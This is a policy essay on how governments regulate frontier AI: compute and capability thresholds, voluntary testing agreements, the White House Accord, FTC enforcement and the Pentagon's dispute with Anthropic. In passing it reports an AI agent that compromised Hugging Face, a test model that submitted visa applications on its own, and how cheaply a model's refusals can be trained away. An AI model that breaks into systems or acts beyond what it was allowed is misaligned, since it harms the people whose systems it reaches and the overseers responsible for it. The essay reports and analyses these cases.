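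A legislature that wants to keep covering models with the same abilities therefore has to lower its threshold, while one that wants to cover only the leading developers has to raise it. In Europe the pressure has been to raise it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to spare local firms. According to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, the Commission can change the threshold without new legislation but had not committed to doing so as of April 2026, although observers expected tens of models to cross it within months. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but can only recommend changes. A California State Assembly analysis shows that legislators removed the attorney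 general's power to adjust the definition while narrowing the bill to meet opponents' concerns.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommended using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and no longer trying to track a fixed level of ability. A regulator could do that, but it would stop covering models with dangerous abilities as those abilities came to require less compute. A model that alarmed officials in 2026 might fall outside the top 20 by 2028 while being just as dangerous.

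### Testing for capability

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), relies on a classified benchmark of advanced cyber abilities instead of a compute figure. It directs agencies to build the benchmark and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA. Covered models are eligible for a voluntary review before release.

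This trigger tracks the danger much more closely than a count of operations does, at least in cybersecurity. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological virus but couldn't break into a network. Developers also can't work out in advance whether a model will be covered. They can ask the government about a model in development, but under the order the government will share its assessments only "as appropriate". De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that a developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether its model will face review.

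Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that developers can't contest a secret benchmark. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote, in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. He is right about the law, but the NSA still needs access to a hosted model to test it properly before release, and a developer that wants to avoid the label has little reason to help testers get the best performance from its model.

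### Company size and official designation

A developer's revenue is easy to check but is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. California, New York and Illinois place heavier duties on "large frontier developers", defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates prevents a large company from avoiding these duties by putting its model in a small subsidiary. But a start-up can train an enormous model on investors' money before it has many customers, and a company whose revenue first passes $500 million in February does not count as large until the following January. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable". California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks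 in future. The law uses revenue only to add duties, so a smaller developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations still has some.

Designation lets officials cover a model that falls below a numerical threshold. Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a general-purpose model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Developers can't easily design a model to avoid designation, but officials have to notice the model first. Officials could also use the power to punish a critic or spare a favoured company, which is harder to do with a published threshold.

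### Hard cases

A small model specialised for hacking might have 8 billion parameters and be trained on 10 trillion tokens. Its training would take 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about a twentieth of the EU's threshold, and its developer might have no revenue. The Commission might also be unable to designate it under the AI Act, because that power covers only general-purpose models, and the Commission excludes models that are competent only at a narrow set of tasks. The NSA's benchmark fits this case best, but the government has to find the model before it can test it, and a criminal group won't submit its model voluntarily.

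Large harmless models are easier to handle. The Commission's guidelines exclude models that only forecast the weather or play chess, however much computation they used. A mediocre general chatbot trained wastefully with 3 × 10^25 operations would be presumed to be covered, but its developer could submit benchmark results to show that it trails the frontier. The developer bears the burden of proof, has to meet the extra duties in the meantime, and can't use its safeguards as grounds for exemption. SB 53's definition has no equivalent exception for a weak general model above 10^26 operations. The NSA's benchmark would presumably exclude both the chatbot and the weather model.

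Modified open-weight models are harder to classify. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Austrian regulator estimates that Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, so the threshold for that model is about 1.3 × 10^25. The law firm Freshfields notes that if the modifier can't find or estimate the original figure for a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25. Training away a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of either amount, so someone who does this to Llama 3 405B wouldn't take on a provider's duties.

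California counts the computation used in later modifications towards a model's total, but it defines a frontier developer by the computation that the person has used or intends to use. Someone who modifies a model on a few rented chips therefore appears to fall outside the definition, although the law firm Cooley advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether it covers them. A capability test could detect the modification, but only if somebody submitted the modified model. The practical remedy is to test an open-weight model with its safeguards removed before the developer publishes the weights, since some users will run it that way.

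Every trigger works poorly for systems of many cooperating agents. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), the agent that compromised Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on two OpenAI models. Connecting existing models requires no new training, so it adds nothing to either model's count of training computation. Counting the computation used to run them would hardly help. If 1,000 copies of the 400-billion-parameter model each wrote 100 million tokens, they would perform about 8 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the computation used to train it.

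Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* gives designs that combine several agents as an example of technology that may challenge compute-based rules. De Mooy says reviews of individual models can also miss such systems. A capability test can cover such a system only if testers assemble the agents much as an attacker would, and a customer can always combine them differently later.

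### Compute as a screen

Many specialists would use compute to select models for scrutiny and capability tests to decide on further restrictions. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argued that compute was the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve a closer look. The later study for the Commission, which Heim also worked on, warned that the link between capability and compute in the main training run had weakened. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also concluded that compute thresholds may work best as an inexpensive initial filter.

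In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, questioned compute thresholds and asked whether regulators should evaluate a system's actual risks instead. Someone would still have to choose which systems to evaluate, because testing is expensive. If CAISI spent its whole $10 million budget on testing 200 models, it would have $50,000 for each, and thorough testing on a single cyber range could use that up.

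Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* is more sceptical. It accepts thresholds as a temporary way to get leading developers talking to the government, but rejects them for rules that impose real burdens. This objection is stronger against laws that impose lasting duties on developers just because a model crosses the threshold than against a screen that leads only to a test. For a screen, missing a dangerous model is also the worse error, because it could leave a country unprepared, while testing a harmless one only wastes some money. That favours a fairly low threshold with light initial consequences, and a separate power to examine models below it.

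No formula determines where the line should be. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposed international agreements that would prohibit training above a set limit, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using capability evaluations to adjust the line over time. Officials could lower it if smaller models began to show dangerous capabilities in tests, or raise it if models well above it kept showing none.

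Capability should count for more where the tests for it are good. If a model repeatedly takes over a realistic network in cyber attack tests, officials have a sound reason to act, whatever it cost to train. In biology, written tests and laboratory trials have given very different results, so a low score shouldn't exempt a large model from all scrutiny. The AI Act comes closest to combining capability and compute in this way. It presumes that models above a compute threshold are covered, but developers can rebut the presumption and regulators can designate models below the threshold. The American order has a capability test but no public threshold for when developers should approach the government. Adding one would bring in the large developers, but officials would still need intelligence work to find a small hacking model whose maker wants to stay hidden.

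## Influence without a binding order

A developer can legally refuse to let the NSA or CAISI test a hosted model. But by May 2026, five developers had signed testing agreements with CAISI, and in June OpenAI limited the release of a new model because the government asked it to. A government has influence over a developer when it can change the developer's conduct without a legally binding order.

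Officials can influence an AI developer without a binding order in several ways. They can offer information that only the state has, such as a warning that a foreign intelligence service is trying to break into the developer's servers. A company that turns down this help is no worse off than before. They can also offer access to government buyers or to the people who write technical standards, and a company that refuses may lose ground to its rivals. They can praise or blame a company publicly, which affects its standing with customers, investors and staff. Officials can also threaten harsher measures, such as an investigation or an export restriction, and a company that defies the threat ends up worse off than if they had never contacted it.

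One conversation can combine all of these. When a cabinet secretary who administers export controls asks a developer for a favour, the developer knows he has that power even if he doesn't mention it.

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described enforcement as a pyramid. Most of the work happens at the base, where the regulator persuades. If a company won't cooperate, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then to civil penalties, criminal prosecution and finally the suspension or loss of the company's licence. It moves back down when the company complies. Persuasion works in this model because companies know about the sanctions above it, so the regulator seldom needs the most severe ones. Ayres and Braithwaite also argued that a regulator with only one drastic sanction has a problem, because companies may doubt that it would ever use it.

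Federal officials can try to persuade developers of frontier models or impose a drastic sanction, but they have few options in between. No federal agency can fine a developer for skipping a test or suspend its licence, because developers don't need one to release models. But the Commerce Department can restrict exports, and in June 2026 it used that power to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which Anthropic then took offline. This gave other developers less reason to doubt that officials would use such a sanction.

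### Persuasion and coercion

American courts have had to decide when official persuasion becomes coercion, mainly in free speech cases. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent a book distributor lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission couldn't ban a book or fine anyone, but its notices reminded the distributor that the commission could recommend prosecutions to the attorney general. A police officer later visited to ask what the distributor had done about the lists. The distributor stopped selling the books. The Supreme Court found that the distributor had not stopped voluntarily, and that the commission had run an unconstitutional system of informal censorship.

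The Court returned to the question in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, claimed that New York's chief financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had privately offered to go easy on the insurer Lloyd's over unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The justices unanimously allowed the case to proceed, holding that an official may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not use her powers to threaten others into punishing or suppressing the group's speech. Courts consider the official's wording and tone, her authority over the recipient, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether she mentioned adverse consequences.

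These rulings may give AI developers little protection. Both concern speech, and lawyers dispute how far releasing a model counts as speech. A developer would also have to sue officials whose goodwill it wants to keep. But the factors in *Vullo* are useful outside court for telling a request from a disguised order.

### Testing by agreement

CAISI's testing agreements rely almost entirely on persuasion. Its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. On 5 May 2026, NIST announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to MeriTalk, Chris Fall, then CAISI's new director, said the new agreements would help CAISI expand its work "at a critical moment".

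The agreements cover tests before and after release, and joint research on capabilities and security. If a test result is alarming, CAISI can tell the developer and other officials, but it can't stop the release. In return for taking part, the developer has its model examined by outsiders who may know about threats it doesn't, and it can tell customers that a government body has tested the model.

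CAISI has also renegotiated the two 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Officials could therefore change what the government looked for without asking Congress. A later administration could do the same, or drop a type of test.

UK AISI also gets access by agreement, but Britain has much weaker sanctions to use against developers that refuse. It can't stop Anthropic from selling to American customers, yet the institute tested Mythos Preview. This suggests that developers can sometimes be persuaded without the threat of a severe penalty. The institute is much better funded than CAISI and publishes detailed results, so a developer gets a skilled and credible evaluation. But a company that expected an embarrassing result could still withhold its model, and the institute could do little about it. In the United States, the same company would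 have to consider the Commerce Department's export powers.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 added a formal procedure. Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October. It can first ask the government whether the model is a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides, using the classified benchmark of cyber abilities. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access from 1 September, under terms that protect the developer's secrets and limit what officials may do with the model. The developer and the government together choose which banks and power companies will get the model. On 1 October these "trusted partners" receive it and can start looking for weaknesses in their own systems.

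The order sets no date for general release. In the text the White House issued, the access period of up to 30 days comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners". The public could therefore wait considerably longer than 30 days if those partners need time for repairs. News reports, including DW's, have often described the procedure instead as 30 days of access before public release.

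Every step is voluntary for the developer. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a new model. This limit applies only to section 3 and leaves the Commerce Department's export powers untouched. The order also sets no standard for a model to pass and no procedure for what happens if officials find something alarming on the 29th day.

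The law firm Ropes & Gray expects the voluntary framework to become more binding in practice over time. If most large developers take part, their practice could become the standard of care, the level of caution that courts and customers expect of a responsible company. A developer that stayed out would then take a legal and commercial risk, even though no rule required it to join. Ropes & Gray also notes that the choice of trusted partners could affect competition, since some companies would get the most capable models before their rivals. Foreign developers may face objections at home if they give a model to an American intelligence agency.

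The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to build the benchmark and the framework. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates were still asking Trump on 9 September to publish the framework.

An earlier draft of the order gave the government up to 90 days with a covered model. Some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group. Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that Trump signed the new version less than two weeks after postponing the ceremony. The new version shortened the period to 30 days, which led Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) to describe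 the order as friendlier to business.

Sean Cooksey of BGR Group, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, considered this only a minor win for the technology industry. The government would still decide which models were covered and help choose who got them first, and companies still feared that the voluntary system would become mandatory. BGR Group also noted that the draft had agencies consult the director of NIST directly, while the signed order sends that consultation through Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Three weeks later, Lutnick was discussing a new model with OpenAI's chief executive.

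### GPT-5.6's staged release

OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 in late June, before the agencies had finished the framework. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model on 24 June with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that such intervention was now normal for models that capable.

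Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. Fortune (2026) quoted the company as saying that it had started with a limited preview "at their request" and had told the government which partners were taking part. Tom's Guide's *The Trump administration just quietly changed how OpenAI will launch* (2026) relayed a report from The Information, a technology news site, that officials would approve customers one by one. Such approval would give the government a veto over each sale, which OpenAI's own statement does not mention.

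OpenAI complied but objected publicly. In a blog post quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, the company wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and from people who defend computer systems. It said it had accepted the process for the short term as the best way to release the models more widely within weeks.

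CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had lifted the restrictions. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available that month.

Some of the factors in *Vullo* suggest that this was coercion, and others suggest that it was not. Lutnick's department had authority over exports and had just used it against Anthropic, and OpenAI would almost certainly have seen the connection. But neither Axios nor Fortune reported that he threatened OpenAI, which called its decision voluntary. That description is weak evidence, since a company that felt threatened might also call its cooperation voluntary.

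### When complying is cheaper

A simple calculation shows how the possibility of a sanction can make a voluntary request effective. All its figures are invented. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $20 million a day. Officials ask for a 30-day delay, which would cost $600 million. If the developer refuses, they may force it to shut the model down for 54 days, which would cost $1,080 million. If p is the chance of a shutdown after a refusal, complying is cheaper when:

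600 < p × 1,080, or p > 0.556

The developer should therefore comply if it thinks the chance of a shutdown is more than about 56%. At 40%, refusing has an expected cost of only $432 million, so it should refuse. The length of the delay makes a large difference:

| Delay requested | Cost of complying | Complying is cheaper if the chance of a shutdown exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $280 million | 26% |
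| 30 days | $600 million | 56% |
| 90 days | $1,800 million | No chance is high enough |

With these figures, the 90 days in the May draft would have cost more than the shutdown, so complying wouldn't have been worthwhile even if the shutdown were certain. In this example, a government with a limited sanction gets more cooperation by asking for less.

The calculation also assumes that complying removes the risk of a shutdown. If officials might still shut down a cooperative developer's model, with probability q, complying costs less only when p, the chance of a shutdown after a refusal, exceeds q by more than 55.6 percentage points. If q is 20%, p would have to be above about 76%. Officials therefore lose influence if they punish companies that cooperate or if their decisions look arbitrary.

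A real developer would also consider that customers might leave for a rival during the delay, and that complying might earn goodwill in Washington that helps with its next release. A developer that believed its model was dangerous might want the delay regardless of any sanction.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By September 2026 officials worried both about AI agents that broke into other people's systems and about what customers might do with a model. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page list of voluntary commitments. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduced most of the text.

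The companies promised internal controls to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls are also meant to stop models from hacking into systems or gaining unintended access. An internal team is to check that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator is to assess them independently. An independent committee of the board is to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

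The Accord creates no role for a government inspector. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the agreement doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method, so two companies could report clean audits that measured different things. The signatories agreed only that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law as the technology develops. When asked whether the agreement was binding, Trump said it was "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

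Presidents have used this approach before. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) compared the Accord with the voluntary safety commitments that President Biden obtained from similar companies in July and September 2023. The law firm also warned that the signatories' plan to meet regularly and set standards together carries legal risk. Competitors who agree on how to run their businesses can break antitrust law, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development. Companies that each obeyed a statute would be less exposed to such claims, because Congress would have set the common standard.

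On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials led by Jay Clayton that is to recommend a federal response to advanced AI. Its three vice chairs are Emil Michael of the Defense Department, Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the group adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. Its 120 days therefore end on 12 February 2027.

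That week the Force's leaders also told AI companies that delayed notification, inadequate corrective action and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The meeting did not cover new laws or rules, but the charter proposes examining whether to make such warnings a legal duty, according to the Hindustan Times. Companies that report promptly now may hope to avoid a stricter duty later.

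The warning is closer to coercion than the request to OpenAI was, because the speakers have power over the companies and their words suggest unpleasant consequences. But they were asking for prompt reports of security incidents, and a court would probably find that demand easier to justify than an attempt to suppress a book or an opinion.

On 5 November the Justice Department also announced its own task force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and to act as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* reported that the task force will develop guidance on how to evaluate companies' compliance measures. If prosecutors gave a company credit for good controls, the company would have a practical reason to keep promises like those in the Accord.

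### How a promise becomes enforceable

Consumer-protection law can give a voluntary promise legal force. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and is material, meaning it would probably affect their decisions. A developer may have no legal duty to hire an auditor, but it could still break the law by falsely telling customers that it has hired one.

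The FTC often settles a first case with an order that requires the company to be truthful about the same subject for many years. If the company breaks that order, the FTC can seek civil penalties. In 2011, for example, Facebook settled charges that it had broken promises about users' privacy. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the resulting order.

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026, the day after the Accord was signed, that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported that the inquiry had been under way for months, so the Accord can't have caused it. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that in October the agency sent both companies civil subpoenas for marketing materials and documents about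 security incidents and safeguards. Investigators could then compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew. By early October the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation.

The subpoenas are binding, unlike anything in the Accord, but they require the companies to hand over information, not to change how they build or release models. Ferguson leads the agency that issued them and also helps run the group that asks the same companies to cooperate voluntarily. Ayres and Braithwaite's model would predict that this overlap increases cooperation. But a company might also become less frank with the Force if it thought an early warning could be used as evidence against it.

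Deception law works best on specific promises. It is much easier to disprove "An outside auditor reviewed our controls this year" than "We have robust internal controls", a phrase close to the Accord's wording. The FTC would also have to show that a promise made at the White House was likely to mislead consumers and affect their choices, which might be difficult if few customers had heard of it. And if the agency enforced such promises strictly, companies' lawyers would probably advise them to promise less, or to promise only that they would try.

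### Speed and weak commitment

Influence is fast. The administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 about three weeks after Trump signed the order, before the official framework existed. It could lift the limits as soon as it was satisfied with the tests. A statute with a fixed 90-day waiting period would have kept GPT-5.6 from the public until late September, whatever CAISI found. Officials can also change an informal request when a new danger appears, as they did when agents began to break into real systems.

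But influence can't hold anyone to a commitment for long. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised the Force for lacking a durable strategy authorised by Congress, the Hindustan Times reported. A developer can leave a voluntary scheme when it becomes expensive, and the next president can abandon it or use it for other purposes. A voluntary scheme also covers only those who agree to join. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but isn't among the Accord's six signatories, while Meta and Nvidia signed the Accord but aren't among the five developers whose testing agreements CAISI had announced by May. A Chinese company that publishes open-weight models has little reason to care about praise from the White House.

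The best evidence of compliance comes from specific requests. OpenAI said it disliked the staged release but went ahead with one anyway, so the government probably changed OpenAI's conduct. The testing agreements have also given CAISI access to hosted models that it had no power to demand. The Accord's effect is much harder to judge. Crowell & Moring observed that many AI developers already had internal safety teams, so a company could keep part of its promise by carrying on as before.

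Members of the Force met the Accord's signatories on 3 December 2026, and the White House then announced deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, the first deadline, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have their independent board committees meet to review compliance. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

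On this timetable, a company could hire its auditor a month before it had minimum standards for the auditor to apply. The dates do make the promises easier to check, since a company will either have an auditor on 31 December or not. Outsiders will be able to judge some of the work for themselves if the companies name their auditors and publish what the auditors examined, but not if the companies announce only that they have complied.

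## Government buying power and emergency powers

Officials who can't order a developer to do something can sometimes make it a condition of buying from them. A government contract may require the developer to keep a model's weights on approved servers, report break-ins promptly, or let the customer test each new version before staff use it. Only companies that want the business have to accept such terms, but once they sign, the government can enforce the terms, unlike those of the Accord.

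Security accreditation sets conditions for many vendors at once. Before a federal agency moves its data to a commercial cloud service, the service normally needs authorisation under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which reviews its security controls. Anthropic's Claude models received this authorisation in June 2025 at the highest levels for unclassified information, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company also held a Top Secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting. Its rivals must meet the same standards to win the same work, and Congress didn't need to pass an AI law to impose them.

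Officials can also exclude a supplier. The Commerce Department and the Navy have blocked the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models on government devices, and a bipartisan bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would bar federal agencies from using models tied to foreign adversaries, R&D World reported.

The effect on the developer depends on how broad the exclusion is. If the Pentagon stops buying a model, the developer loses one customer. If the Pentagon also forbids its contractors to use the model in military work, the developer loses sales to many other companies. An order that contractors stop all dealings with the developer would go much further, since an aircraft maker could not use the model even for its payroll. The Defense Production Act provides a separate power to compel a developer to supply a model. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with all of these measures in a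 single meeting.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security work. The Pentagon's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", the use of weapons that select and attack targets without human control. These two limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them or to see how the Pentagon was using Claude. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

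That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the limits.

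Anthropic objected partly on technical grounds. Amodei told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible new kinds of monitoring that lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote existing law. In a public statement on 26 February, he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to the demand. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

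Hegseth told Amodei that the concerns were "understandable" but that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the formal reasons in a memorandum on 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. In a later court declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit.

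In November Michael gave a simpler explanation on CNBC, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, the work that the Pentagon's suppliers do. Those restrictions are broader than the two in the court record. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued more generally for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, that the military faces operational uncertainty when a vendor it depends on reserves control over lawful uses.

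This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, and a fair reason to keep Claude out of the weapons that contractors build for it. But it doesn't explain why a contractor that makes aircraft should stop using Claude for its payroll.

On the afternoon of 27 February, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" in a social media post and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation in his own post and said no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. The formal determinations of 3 March were narrower, covering only the use of Claude in the Pentagon's systems and in contractors' work for the Pentagon. The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. On 4 March, Michael told Amodei by email that he thought they were "very close" on the draft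 contract.

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws that define supply-chain risk differently. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, grew out of a 2010 measure against attacks on military systems and defines it as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, challenging the use of the first law in a federal district court in California and the use of the second in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

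| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California district court | Blocked Trump's and Hegseth's directives and the § 3252 designation for the time being |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the § 4713 designation, but sped up the case |
| 27 August | California district court | Ruled the directives and the § 3252 designation unlawful |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the § 4713 designation by two votes to one |

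In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had violated the company's right to due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under § 3252. By then the government had stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere with a model in use. A deployed Claude model doesn't change, Anthropic can't access it, and the Pentagon tests each replacement before approving it.

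Lin also noted that officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he called it a threat, and the government later discussed working with the company on its Mythos model. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had breached the separation of powers, and some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out his order. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI vendor.

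The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April, with the United States at war, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets vital AI technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. They read § 4713 as not requiring a bad motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions and "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions in the other case, ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported.

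The majority also found it sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply altered updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since fixed those problems. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

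The majority's reading could apply to almost any frontier developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. But rival models are just as opaque, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than they were in this respect. A defence secretary still has to find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but this may not be much of a restraint, because the majority accepted Hegseth's findings on those points.

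On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse wrote that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

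Meanwhile, both rulings stand, so the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Other agencies can still buy Claude, and contractors can use it for their other work.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that factories would put military orders first. Title I lets the president require a company to accept a contract needed for national defence and fill it ahead of other customers' orders. Wilful disobedience is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Title III provides loans and purchase commitments to expand production, and Title VII lets the government demand information from companies. Most of these powers expire unless Congress periodically renews them.

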